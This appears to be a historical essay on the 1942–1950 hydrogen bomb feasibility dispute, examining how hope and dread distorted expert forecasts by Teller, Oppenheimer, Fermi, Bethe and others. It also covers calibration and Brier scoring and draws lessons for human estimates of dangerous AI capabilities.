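# Hope and the Hydrogen Bomb: Guarding Expert Estimates of Dangerous Capabilities Against Wishful Thinking

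## The hydrogen bomb dispute and the problem it poses for expert estimates

The hydrogen bomb is a nuclear weapon that uses the fusion of hydrogen nuclei, whereas the atomic bombs of 1945 worked by splitting heavy nuclei. In *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Hans Bethe (1950) estimated that a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb would destroy almost every building within ten miles, and that its flash would kill people twenty or more miles away. Many of the physicists who knew enough to build a hydrogen bomb dreaded it, because it had few possible targets other than large cities and everyone in them.

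Some scientists hoped the hydrogen bomb would turn out to be impossible, and several of them were advising the United States government on whether it could be built. This is a general problem, because the people best able to judge whether anyone can build a dangerous thing are often the people who care most about the answer. They have spent years learning about the subject, and usually came to have feelings about it along the way. A government that wants a *feasibility estimate*, meaning a judgement of whether people can get something to work, best given as a probability with a date, will therefore have trouble finding an expert who has no feelings about the answer.

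### People and dates

The dispute involved two official bodies. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), an agency with five commissioners, took over American nuclear weapons work from the military at the start of 1947. The General Advisory Committee (GAC) was its panel of nine scientific and technical advisers.

Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born theorist, led the wartime studies of the hydrogen bomb, which the physicists called the Super, and never stopped wanting it. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and afterwards chaired the GAC. Bethe was Teller's boss during the war as head of the laboratory's Theoretical Division, and stayed on as a consultant. Enrico Fermi, the most eminent physicist on the GAC, was cautious and hated to be wrong. Robert Serber, a Los Alamos theorist who moved to Berkeley, was known among his colleagues as a critic.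 Stanislaw Ulam, a Los Alamos mathematician, undermined Teller's original design and then helped to replace it. Lewis Strauss, an admiral and AEC commissioner, wanted an effort on the scale of the one that had produced the atomic bomb. But in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman, three of the five commissioners recommended against going ahead. The other two, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach the Soviet Union in secret first, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

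Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, a history of the dispute drawn largely from archives, argue that almost no one but Teller was consistently for or against the bomb. Oppenheimer and Fermi endorsed the Super during the war and opposed it in the autumn of 1945. By early 1947 Fermi was urging work on it again, and Oppenheimer went along uneasily. In October 1949 both opposed it again.

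Six dates are enough to follow the story:

- 1942: Fermi and Teller discuss the idea over lunch, and physicists at a summer conference in Berkeley conclude that such a bomb is possible.
- 1946: A conference at Los Alamos judges the first design, later called the "classical Super", likely to work.
- 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb in August. In October the GAC advises against an all-out effort to build the Super.
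- 1950: On 31 January, in the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman announces that he has told the AEC to continue its work on the weapon. By the summer Ulam and Fermi have found serious faults in the classical Super.
- 1951: Between February and April, Teller and Ulam arrive at a different design.
- 1952: On 1 November the United States tests a device of the new design in the Pacific, and it works.

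The dates for 1951 and 1952 come from *The spark of the Super* (Chadwick, 2026), a short account by a current director at Los Alamos. Chadwick credits Fermi with the original suggestion, whereas Bethe credited Teller.

### Judges with a stake in the answer

Very few people could judge the Super, so nobody could have recruited a dozen well-informed people with no preference about the answer. The work was top secret, and Galison and Bernstein describe physicists who rarely spoke of it outside their own circle and sometimes could not discuss a technical problem with a colleague. By Teller's count, only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for about eleven months in total. Bethe at first also remembered the effort as small, but later, based on the laboratory's monthly reports, he put it at half the Theoretical Division's work.

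In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954 and published in 1982, Bethe recalled that he joined the work in the summer of 1950 hoping to prove that nobody could make such weapons. Teller said in a Web of Stories interview that when he tried to recruit Fermi, Fermi answered that he hoped the bomb would not work and that everybody, including the Soviets, would be happier if it did not. This is weaker evidence than Bethe's remark about himself, because Teller was recalling another man's words and had been on the other side of the argument.

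Colleagues also worried about Teller's wishes. In March 1946 the physicist Philip Morrison wrote to Serber, urging him to attend the coming conference because somebody critical needed to look at the "ingenious but uncritical work done to date". A year later Fermi told the GAC that the project needed a theorist of Teller's ability who also had "a high degree of pessimism" about it. Galison and Bernstein take these remarks to mean that physicists thought Teller was too committed to the weapon to judge it objectively, which seems the natural reading.

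Neither remedy was quite neutral. Morrison also wanted Serber there because he and his friends hoped to press their policy arguments on the enthusiasts. A pessimist as able as Teller would have been a useful opponent for him, but not necessarily someone whose probabilities one could trust.

### Three ways an estimate can go wrong

Suppose a physicist tells a committee that a weapon has a 30 per cent chance of working, when a fair reading of the evidence would put it at 70. She may have made an *ordinary error*, through a miscalculation, poor data or an incomplete model. She may be engaging in *wishful thinking*, which is sincerely believing something more strongly because one wants it to be true. In this case, she dreads the weapon and, without noticing, has been too uncritical of every argument that it will fail. Or she may believe the chance is 70 per cent but say 30 because she expects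 the committee to fund the weapon if it hears the higher figure. This is *strategic misreporting*, which is stating an estimate one does not hold in order to influence a decision.

The committee hears "30 per cent" in every case, but it would need to respond differently to each. Better data and a second reviewer help with ordinary error. They help less when a person weighs the new data with the same bias, and not at all when a person already has the right answer and is withholding it.

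Project planners have argued over the same distinction for years. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, compared technical, psychological and political explanations of bad forecasts for roads, railways and bridges. He argued that if the causes were only technical, the errors should centre on zero and shrink as methods improved. Instead, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 per cent for rail, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 per cent for roads, and the forecasts had not improved in seventy years.

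That is good evidence of bias, but the bias could be self-deception or lying, since both produce low cost estimates. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) describes discussing this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had attributed the overruns to honest optimism, while Flyvbjerg blamed deliberate distortion. They eventually agreed that both occur, and that distortion plays a larger part as the stakes and political pressure rise. Flyvbjerg also reports that a consultant asked an engineer why the cost estimates were always too low, and the engineer replied that nothing would get built if they were honest.

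There are two reasons for caution in applying this to weapons. First, Flyvbjerg's "optimism bias" is broader than wishful thinking, since people can be too hopeful out of habit or because they ignore how similar projects went, rather than because they want a particular outcome. Second, he could find the bias only because he had hundreds of finished projects to average over. There was only one hydrogen bomb, and a single wrong forecast about it looks much the same whatever caused the error.

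Experimental evidence suggests that wishful thinking extends to things people fear. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, asked participants to identify patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. Across five experiments with 1,714 people, participants were worse at recognising the patterns linked to a shock or loss, and the effect was stronger when the patterns were ambiguous. The evidence on the Super in 1949 was also very ambiguous, though assessing a theory of thermonuclear burning is very different from identifying a pattern on a screen.

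Advisers had a motive to misreport their estimates, whether or not any of them did. Bethe pointed out in 1950 that by deciding to build the bomb, the United States had told the Russians it thought the project feasible, and so might have prompted them to try. An adviser who saw that would have had a reason to keep a high estimate quiet, even without wanting to sway Washington.

### Desire can push either way

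Enthusiasm for the bomb, as well as dread of it, could distort an expert's estimates. The planners Flyvbjerg studied wanted their railways, and their estimates erred in favour of building them.

By Bethe's account, the hydrogen bomb is an example of this. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, given at the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, Bethe said new calculations had shown that the technical optimism of autumn 1949 rested on a very shaky basis. In his history, he did not blame Teller for the wrong calculations of 1946, since no machine then existed that could have done them properly. But he reported that people at Los Alamos blamed Teller for leading the country into a large programme on the basis of calculations he must have known were incomplete. If that is fair, a single forecast contained both an ordinary error and the effect of enthusiasm. But Bethe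 had taken the other side and by his own account wrote in some anger, so his verdict on Teller should be treated with the same caution as Teller's memory of Fermi.

### One design or any route

Someone comes home without her keys. There may be a spare under the flowerpot, which she gives a 30 per cent chance. There may be an unlatched window (20 per cent), or a neighbour at home with another spare (50 per cent). If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them works is

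1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.72.

She lifts the flowerpot and finds nothing, so the chance that this plan works drops from 0.30 to zero. Her chance of getting in by one of the ways on her list drops only from 0.72 to 0.60. Her overall chance of getting in is somewhat higher than that, because there are ways in that she has not thought of yet.

*Feasibility of one design* is whether a particular proposed way of reaching a result will work. *Feasibility by any route* is whether people can reach the result in any way, including ways nobody has thought of yet. The probability by any route is at least as high as the probability for one design, and may be much higher. In practice the routes are seldom independent, because one unknown fact about nature can rule out several at once, so multiplying their probabilities of failure gives only a guide.

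In 1950 Bethe hoped to show that nobody, in America or in Russia, could build a hydrogen bomb by any route. Ulam's calculations counted against only one design, the classical Super. Bethe was happy with the result, and when he later wrote about it he was careful to say that it concerned the original design. Within a year there was another design, which worked. The sceptics had been right about the classical Super, but anyone who concluded from this that nobody would build a hydrogen bomb was wrong.

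Bethe thought it unfair to hold this against the sceptics. The new idea surprised him about as much as the discovery of fission had surprised physicists in 1939, and he called it folly to count on such miracles. This seems right for an official deciding whether to pay for hardware, since nobody can build a design that does not exist, but it is much less convincing for someone estimating whether a danger is coming. Leaving unknown routes out of that estimate gives them a probability of zero, yet by Bethe's own comparison one field had two such surprises within twelve years. It is still hard to know how much to allow for them, because nobody keeps a list of the surprises that failed to arrive.

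### Scoring a forecast

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80 per cent chance, about 80 in 100 of them happen.

The usual measure of a single forecast is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster whose average score is above 0.25 would have done better to answer 0.5 every time, since that answer always scores 0.25.

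The score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and states *p*. Her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes 0.8 and says so can expect 0.16; if she says 0.5 instead she can expect 0.25. Of course this only restrains a person who cares about her score, and a physicist who thinks a false number might prevent a catastrophe will probably accept a bad one.

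An estimate needs a number before it can be scored. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the weapon a "better than even chance" of being produced within five years. This was more than most advisers offered, and it included a deadline. But "better than even" could mean 0.51, which would have scored 0.24 when the bomb worked, or 0.95, which would have scored 0.0025. Even with an exact figure, one event is weak evidence of calibration, since things given a 20 per cent chance should still happen one time in five.

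### The same problem with AI

A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological or cyber attack. Governments and developers want to know in advance whether such a capability is achievable and by when. Many of the people best placed to tell them build the systems or study their dangers for a living.

Experts wish for different things, and their job titles don't reliably predict what they wish for. An engineer with shares in the company may prefer to think its next model is harmless, because a dangerous one would be delayed. The same engineer may also enjoy believing that the company is about to do something extraordinary. A safety researcher may hope the capability never arrives, or may have warned of it for years and want to be proved right. Anyone who expects an estimate to bring on new rules or hold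 them off also has a reason to skew it.

AI evaluators have one advantage over the GAC, whose members wrote in 1949 that no experiment short of an actual test would add much to their confidence. An evaluator can try an AI system on parts of a dangerous task long before anyone uses it to do harm. But a system that fails with one set of instructions may succeed with better ones, or with extra tools or further training. An evaluator who hopes the system is safe will find it easy to report that it can't do the task at all, when the test showed only that it failed under one setup.

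## The April 1946 conference and the forecasts before it

According to Fitzpatrick's *Igniting the Light Elements* (1998), Teller first worked through the idea of a hydrogen bomb by hand after his lunch with Fermi, and decided that it would fail. Early in 1942 he arrived in Chicago with nothing to do for the first few days, and asked another physicist, Emil Konopinski, to help him prove that it would fail before the summer conference at Berkeley. Instead they found a way around each obstacle. By about the first of July, Teller recalled, "we even thought we knew precisely how to do it".

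### Forecasts from 1942 to 1945

Teller brought the idea of a hydrogen bomb to Berkeley, and it dominated the meeting. Galison and Bernstein report that his early equations used only the roughest approximations. By those estimates, the bomb would work so well that it might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust. More careful calculations removed that fear and left the physicists thinking they could make the bomb.

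Some of the physicists at Berkeley had doubts. Serber told Fitzpatrick that he had thought Teller's calculations over-optimistic, and elsewhere he described Teller arriving every morning with a bright idea, which Bethe would prove wrong overnight. Bethe later said that he had not believed in the Super "from the first minute". But in a sworn statement in 1954, he recalled that in 1942 the physicists expected the atomic bomb to be so simple that they could put their main effort into the thermonuclear one. These memories may both be right, since people can work hard on a problem without expecting to succeed. Still, Bethe gave the more sceptical account long after the design had failed, when it was easy to remember having doubted it.

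In February 1944 Teller told the governing board of Los Alamos that his original calculations had overlooked an effect that made the Super much harder to set off. Fitzpatrick notes that Bethe had raised the same effect at Berkeley. The board kept a little theoretical work going for the long term but gave the weapon a low priority for the rest of the war. By October Teller was optimistic again.

The table below lists the main forecasts from then until the end of 1945. Vannevar Bush ran the wartime office for scientific research, and James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was his deputy. Richard Tolman, a physical chemist, chaired a committee on what to do about atomic research after the war. The Scientific Panel, which advised the Secretary of War, consisted of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Norris Bradbury succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos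 in October 1945. Bush and Conant's forecast comes from Fitzpatrick. Bradbury's comes from Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History, Project Y, The Los Alamos Project*, an official history written in 1946 and 1947. The rest come from Galison and Bernstein.

| Date | Who | Forecast | Attitude to the weapon at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Some theorists think it "extremely probable" that people could set off such a reaction | Feared an arms race and wanted international control |
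| 6 October 1944 | Teller | "Reasonable probability" that the Super becomes feasible "a relatively short time after" the first atomic bomb, with about 100 scientists and technicians | Strongly in favour |
| 28 December 1944 | Tolman's committee | Bombs ten thousand times as powerful as atomic bombs "may even be feasible" | Recommended developing them after the war |
| 31 May 1945 | Oppenheimer | Harder than the plutonium bomb; at least three years | In favour of vigorous work after the war |
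| 16 June 1945 | Scientific Panel | A "reasonable presumption" of success, given skilful research | In favour; put it first on a list of proposals |
| 17 August 1945 | Scientific Panel | "Quite favorable technical prospects" | Turning against it |
| 1 October 1945 | Bradbury | It "couldn't happen in our time" | Wanted to know the answer, but put better atomic bombs first |
| 31 October 1945 | Teller | The United States could build one in five years | Strongly in favour |

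None of these men gave a numerical probability. Only Teller's five-year deadline was precise enough to check. When it ran out in October 1950, there was no bomb and his design was in serious trouble. A different design was tested successfully almost exactly two years later. Oppenheimer's three years was a minimum, so a test after more than seven years did not prove him wrong, but an official who heard "at least three years" would have learned little about when to expect a bomb.

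The Scientific Panel's view of whether to build the Super changed faster than its view of whether the bomb would work. Its August letter, which Oppenheimer wrote eight days after the bombing of Nagasaki, combined the favourable technical judgement with a warning that the nation's safety could not rest on its technical prowess. By late September the panel opposed developing the Super, and Compton explained that its members would rather lose a war than win one through the human disaster the bomb would cause. They described how much basic research remained, and Compton suggested revisiting the question in ten years. But Galison and Bernstein record no claim from any of the four that autumn that the bomb would prove impossible.

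In 1945 an alarming forecast about the Super could help the case of people who dreaded it as much as the case of its enthusiasts. Bush and Conant relayed the theorists' high estimate because they hoped it would persuade the government to seek international control before an arms race began. In May 1945 Conant urged Bush to back all-out research and to press equally hard for an international commission. He thought there were five to ten years to do both. Teller also argued, in his letter to Fermi that October, that control would be more stable if everyone knew how large the danger was.

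Bradbury made his remark in a talk to senior staff about keeping the laboratory alive until Congress settled its future. He was proposing experiments to find out whether a Super was feasible, and wanted to assure his listeners that this did not commit them to building one. He also complained that "feasible" was a weasel word that could mean anything from laboratory experiments to an actual bomb. Without this context, his remark looks like the one flat prediction of failure, and a very bad one, since the bomb worked seven years later. Meade (2018), in *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller*, describes Bradbury as sure that the laboratory's next mission would be to replace the crude wartime bombs with better atomic ones, which put him at odds with Teller.

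So he was probably predicting what a shrinking laboratory would do, with little thought for whether the weapon was physically possible. His November 1946 letter to the Atomic Energy Commission supports this reading. He wrote that further study had led to "no decrease in our expectations" that the weapon could be built with the necessary effort, but that this would take a laboratory as large as wartime Los Alamos at its peak.

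### The ENIAC calculations

In the winter of 1945–46 three Los Alamos scientists, Stanley Frankel, Nicholas Metropolis and Anthony Turkevich, tried to replace some of this judgement with calculation. They ran the first full-length problem on ENIAC, a nearly finished electronic computer in Philadelphia. The work took about six weeks. ENIAC could hold only twenty ten-digit numbers at once, so the team stored the data on about a million punched cards and left out several physical effects to make the problem fit.

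According to PBS's *Super Conference*, a short history by the American public broadcaster, the team admitted that these simplifications made conditions more favourable to the bomb than they would really be. That limited what anyone could learn from a good result. Suppose the chance that the design works is 50 per cent before the calculation. A design that really works passes the easy version 95 times in 100, and one that doesn't work still passes 70 times in 100. After a pass, the chance that the design works is

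(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.58.

After a failure it is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.14.

The numbers are invented, but failing an easy test really is strong evidence against a design, while passing one is only weak evidence for it.

Frankel, Metropolis and Turkevich called their work an exercise and a way of testing the machine, and wrote that much of the time should be "written off to education". Fitzpatrick judged that the work did not really answer whether the Super would ignite, still less whether it would keep burning. Teller took the results more seriously than some of his colleagues, and persuaded Oppenheimer to approve a conference to review them.

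### Who came to the conference

The conference took place at Los Alamos in April 1946. Mark (1974), in *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950*, dates it to 18 to 20 April, as do Galison and Bernstein, but Truslow and Smith give 17 to 23 April. Fitzpatrick counts thirty-one people, most of whom had already left the laboratory for university posts and returned only for the conference. They included Teller, Ulam, Serber, Morrison, Bradbury, the three who had run the ENIAC calculation, and John von Neumann, the mathematician who had arranged for them to use the machine. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union, also attended.

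Oppenheimer, Bethe and Fermi stayed away, so the meeting lacked three of the people best able to find fault with Teller's work, including Bethe, who had spent the summer of 1942 doing so.

Morrison had seen the danger and wrote to Oppenheimer, Bethe and Serber, asking each of them to come. By his account, Teller and von Neumann wanted their colleagues' endorsement so that the army would start a sizeable development programme. Morrison pleaded with Serber to attend in spite of "your natural inclination". Galison and Bernstein date the Serber letter to 28 March, from a copy in Oppenheimer's papers, while the notes for chapter nine of Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb* give 26 March for a copy in Bethe's.

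Morrison thought it wrong to avoid the question of technical feasibility, and said that the answer would be valuable in some ways. He did not want the critics to declare the bomb impossible. He worried that a favourable technical verdict might become a decision to build the weapon without anyone consulting the President or the Secretary of State.

### What the conference concluded

The participants examined a single design. Truslow and Smith explain that the laboratory's Super group had chosen it because it was easy to analyze theoretically, and had not tried to make it practical to build or to limit its use of scarce materials. The purpose was to study whether thermonuclear bombs were feasible in principle.

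Examining one convenient design suited the question of whether a superbomb could be built, since one workable design would show that it could. But any confidence that a superbomb was possible depended on how well this design had held up under examination.

Nine people signed the report, which the laboratory issued in June. They wrote that "it is likely that a super-bomb can be constructed and will work", although only a test of a complete bomb could prove it. They judged the design workable on the whole. Participants had doubted some components, but the signatories said that simple modifications would make the model feasible if those doubts proved right. This was a bold promise, because it assumed they could fix faults that nobody had yet properly diagnosed. Calculations in 1950 showed that the design would not work.

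The report also contained serious reservations. The signatories conceded that they did not know how far the reaction would spread once it started, and they called for a detailed calculation. They warned that the project would use a considerable fraction of the country's resources for atomic work over the next few years. They also wrote that any decision to proceed belonged to the highest level of national policy, as Morrison, one of the nine, had wanted.

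Carson Mark, who attended the conference and later led the Theoretical Division, wrote in 1954 that the estimates were rather qualitative and that the conference did not answer the main question of whether any specific design of this type would work well. He argued that if the design had had a large margin of safety, even the rough studies available in 1946 would have been enough to prove that it worked. Those studies had shown only that the problem was very difficult, with the effects for and against the bomb roughly in balance.

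This is a good argument, and it suggests that the rough studies gave reason for doubt. When a crude calculation cannot settle a question, the true answer is probably near the borderline, and small corrections may decide it. Since the ENIAC team had simplified in the bomb's favour, later corrections were more likely to make its prospects look worse than better. Mark, however, knew by 1954 how the corrections had turned out. He also reported that the people working on the problem in 1946 generally believed that some such design could be made to detonate, and Teller was certainly the most enthusiastic of them.

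### The objections to the report

The fullest account of the dissent comes from Serber, who gave it several times late in life. In a 1996 interview with Fitzpatrick, he said that Teller wrote a report at the end of the conference concluding that the bomb was almost certain to work. Serber found this "really incredible". He did not want to discourage Teller from pursuing the idea, but thought the report should be closer to the truth. The two went through the draft together and toned down some of the more extreme statements. Serber then returned to Berkeley, and when the report reached him a couple of months later, it contained none of the changes.

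He had told the same story in a 1992 interview quoted in Brotherhood of the Bomb. He said that he and Teller had agreed on a text, and that Teller then went back to the original: "He just forgot about all the changes we had agreed on."

Serber may not have been the only objector. PBS reports that several scientists who had attended complained that the first draft was far too optimistic, and that some suggested revisions, but that the report came out essentially unchanged. PBS does not name these scientists. "Essentially unchanged" could include small edits, whereas Serber remembered no changes at all.

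Serber recalled a conclusion that the bomb was "almost certain" to work, but the wording in the issued report was "likely". Perhaps somebody did soften the draft, and Serber forgot the change or thought it too small to count. Or perhaps the draft also said "likely", and Serber remembered it as stronger fifty years later. Only a comparison with the draft would settle this.

Accounts of the meeting's mood also differ. Turkevich told Fitzpatrick that it was not terribly optimistic, mostly because the ENIAC results were unpromising. According to PBS, Turkevich and Metropolis reported that, under their favourable assumptions, Teller's bomb could release substantial amounts of energy. Both accounts could be true if some runs came out well and others badly, and Fitzpatrick says that the report's optimism rested on a minority of the ENIAC calculations. If she is right, this is a more serious criticism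 of the report than any about its tone, because a reader in Washington who saw only the conclusion could not have known how many runs had been unfavourable.

Yet Turkevich, Metropolis and Frankel all signed the report. Serber was not among the nine signers, and he was sure that Teller had written the conclusion. It would not be unusual for people to sign a long technical document with a rosier summary than they would have written, particularly when they were leaving for other jobs. The signers may also have agreed with the summary.

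Serber wanted Teller to state less confidence in a bomb that might well work, but he was content for Teller to carry on. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he, or anyone else at the conference, argued that a hydrogen bomb was impossible to build. His later views were similar. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert Serber's Interview (1994)*, he said that in 1949 he had warned Lawrence that Teller's Super "wasn't a practical idea at the moment". But he thought Los Alamos should keep trying to work out what to build, and was astonished to learn that some of the government's advisers wanted to hold back. He is a useful witness because he doubted the design without appearing to dread the weapon.

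### After the conference

The scientists who had worked on the Super finished their reports over the summer of 1946, and most left. According to Mark, only eight theorists remained on the permanent staff at the end of the year, three of whom worked mainly on thermonuclear problems. The detailed calculation the signatories had called for would have to wait for more people and faster machines.

Teller himself became more cautious. After meeting with colleagues in the summer of 1947, he wrote a review acknowledging that the ENIAC work had relied on many simplifying assumptions. According to Fitzpatrick, Teller and his colleagues no longer found its results hopeful by then. Teller still wanted the research to continue, but he recommended waiting about two years before deciding whether to make a considerable effort. This was a large retreat from his 1945 forecast of "five years".

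At the General Advisory Committee's meeting of 28 to 30 March 1947, Oppenheimer proposed giving the Super a low priority. He contended that nobody could resolve the matter within five years but that a full analysis should be possible between 1952 and 1967. The bomb worked in 1952, the first year of that range. Eight weeks before the meeting, Oppenheimer had suggested that it might be wiser to leave the subject alone because so many of their colleagues were prejudiced against weapons, while Fermi had urged the committee to support the work. So Fermi was not trying to stop the research when he asked at the March meeting for a pessimist as able as Teller.

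## Hopes and forecasts from 1949 to the first test in 1952

In August 1949 Teller listed subjects for a coming weapons meeting at Los Alamos and put the hydrogen bomb last. Galison and Bernstein write that even he had given up hope of a vigorous effort. In September an American plane over the North Pacific picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. By early October Strauss, Teller, Lawrence and Lawrence's Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez were campaigning for the Super. Officials now wanted to know within weeks whether a hydrogen bomb would work, though the Soviet test had provided no evidence on that question.

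### What the advisers hoped

The General Advisory Committee (GAC) met in Washington at the end of October. Its members disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the Super, but they reported on 30 October that they all hoped to avoid its development "by one means or another". A person could hold that hope and still think the bomb would be easy to build, since governments might agree not to build it. Six of the eight members present went further in a majority annex to the report, writing that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that the weapon was feasible, at least until the climate of world opinion changed.

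Fermi and Bethe hoped that the laws of physics ruled the bomb out. In the Web of Stories interview, Teller recalled that Fermi, just back from a trip abroad, said he hoped it would not work. Fermi added that Teller might try it, but that he himself would not work on it. The diary of David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, suggests that Fermi was less decided. Lilienthal wrote that on the Saturday of the GAC meeting, Fermi thought one had to explore the weapon and "do it", and that this left open whether to use it. The next day, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex that called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Fermi did work on it at Los Alamos the following year. He may have changed his mind after Truman's decision, or Teller may have remembered the refusal as firmer than it was.

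Bethe told Bradbury in February 1950 that he would stay out of all discussions of the Super. After the Korean War began in June, he reluctantly agreed to help. At the 1954 hearing, Bethe said he had hoped to prove the bomb impossible because he thought a conclusive proof would have been the greatest security the United States could have. This gave him a reason to be biased, since someone who badly wants a proof may stop looking for holes in it too soon. It also gave him a reason to be careful, because a mistaken proof would have protected nobody if the Soviet Union had built the bomb anyway.

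### The forecasts of autumn 1949

On 7 October Lawrence and Alvarez visited Los Alamos and talked to Teller, Ulam, the physicist George Gamow and John Manley, the laboratory's associate director. Alvarez noted in his diary that the four gave the project a "good chance" if there was plenty of one scarce material. Six days later Teller, the project's keenest supporter, wrote to colleagues that they must either develop the Super as early as possible or be able to say with reasonable confidence that it was not feasible.

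Oppenheimer sounded more doubtful. On 21 October he wrote to Conant that he was not sure "the miserable thing will work", or that anyone could get it to a target except by ox cart. But he also wrote that it would be folly to oppose exploring it. By 30 October he had joined the majority who wanted never to build it, a change he later attributed largely to Conant's influence. The report he signed that day gave the weapon better than even odds. His opposition had hardened while his stated forecast had, if anything, become more favourable to the bomb. The comparison is loose, because "not sure" could mean 40 per cent or 80, and the later figure was the whole committee's.

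Bethe came before the GAC on 28 October and stressed the technical problems. Serber came the same day to speak for a reactor that Lawrence wanted. According to Galison and Bernstein, Serber was already convinced that the Super as then conceived would never work, and he was pleased that he did not have to discuss it. The GAC therefore did not hear the opinion of one of the best-informed sceptics in the country.

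The committee said it could not give a probability for any particular model. Its "better than even chance" of success within five years applied to "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem", so it was an estimate of feasibility by any route, and it still held after the design that everyone had in mind at the time failed. The estimate was also conditional on an all-out effort that every member advised against, so it could not have been tested if Truman had taken their advice.

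In the majority annex, signed on the same day, Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wrote that it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop the weapon or that the Russians would have one within ten years. This does not strictly contradict the main report, since something with a 60 per cent chance is by no means certain. But an official who read only the annex would probably have estimated lower odds than one who read only the report. The six had described the odds in both documents over the same weekend and from the same evidence, but in the annex they were arguing against the bomb. Fermi and Rabi disliked the weapon just as much, but their annex did not use technical doubt as an argument.

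Other opponents mostly assumed that the Super could work and argued that it was not worth having. Lee DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology and one of the six, estimated in December that one Super would use up the materials for eight atomic bombs, and that about thirty atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target. He opposed the Super even though, by his own estimate, it would be two to three times cheaper for each square mile destroyed.

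The five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission sent their memorandum to Truman on 9 November. They disagreed about whether to build the bomb, but all five accepted technical premises that included better than even odds of success. The Commission estimated that the bomb would probably take at least three years, and that the Russians could probably build one in about the same time. Around then, Strauss asked Henry Smyth in writing whether there was a reasonable presumption that the Soviets were capable of building a Super, and Smyth, a physicist and one of the three commissioners who opposed the bomb, wrote "yes".

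In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* of 25 November, Strauss (1949) urged the President to develop the hydrogen bomb at the highest priority. He had been on the Pacific coast while his colleagues drafted the memorandum, and wanted to give his views in his own words. He wrote that there was "better than a 50-50 chance" of producing the weapon, and that it would take perhaps two years.

Strauss, a leading advocate, and the GAC, a committee of opponents, had given the same odds within a month of each other. This counts against the idea that hope drove the numbers, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Strauss was not a scientist and had seen the GAC's advice, so he may have repeated its figure. But he did change other estimates. The commissioners had warned that perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, and Strauss replied that later studies put the number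 at many hundreds. He also cut their estimate of the development time from three years to two, which helped his case because it meant that a Russian programme begun some years earlier might be nearly finished. He would presumably have raised the odds as well if he had thought them too low.

### The calculations of 1950

In January Truman announced that work on the weapon would continue. In March he approved preparations for production in a secret order, without waiting for the scientists to establish whether they could build a Super.

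According to Bethe, Los Alamos planned a full calculation of the classical Super in September 1948 and had almost finished the mathematics by the end of 1949, but it did not get computers fast enough to run the calculation until the middle of 1952. Ulam, on his own initiative, checked part of the problem with another mathematician, Cornelius Everett, without waiting for fast machines. They soon found that the 1946 calculations were wrong and that the bomb would need an extraordinary quantity of a material that was very costly to make. Ulam and Fermi found further difficulties in the summer of 1950.

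Estimates of how many atomic bombs the country would have to give up for one hydrogen bomb rose accordingly. In December 1949 DuBridge had put the number at eight for a Super. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, by then chairman of the AEC, told a congressional committee that it might be a hundred or a hundred and fifty.

Wishful thinking is unlikely to explain these results. Fermi had hoped the bomb would fail, but Ulam was one of the four who had given it a good chance of working the previous October. He later wrote that he had never had moral doubts about the work. He thought people should not start projects that might lead to horrible ends, but that once such a possibility existed, it was better to find out whether it was real.

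In his memoirs, Ulam recalled that the news once drove Teller to tears of frustration, while Oppenheimer "seemed rather glad to learn of the difficulties". Von Neumann, who also wanted the bomb, stayed hopeful. Ulam published this a quarter of a century later and was judging Oppenheimer's feelings from his manner, though gladness would fit everything else Oppenheimer had said about the weapon. Since Oppenheimer had not done the calculations, his pleasure could not have produced their results, though it might have made him slow to question them.

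Bethe saw enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb when he visited Los Alamos around 1 April 1950. He tried to defend the GAC's position and met almost universal hostility. The laboratory was working at high speed and continued to do so after Ulam's results put the whole programme in doubt. Much of this effort went into a thermonuclear experiment that Teller had helped plan for spring 1951.

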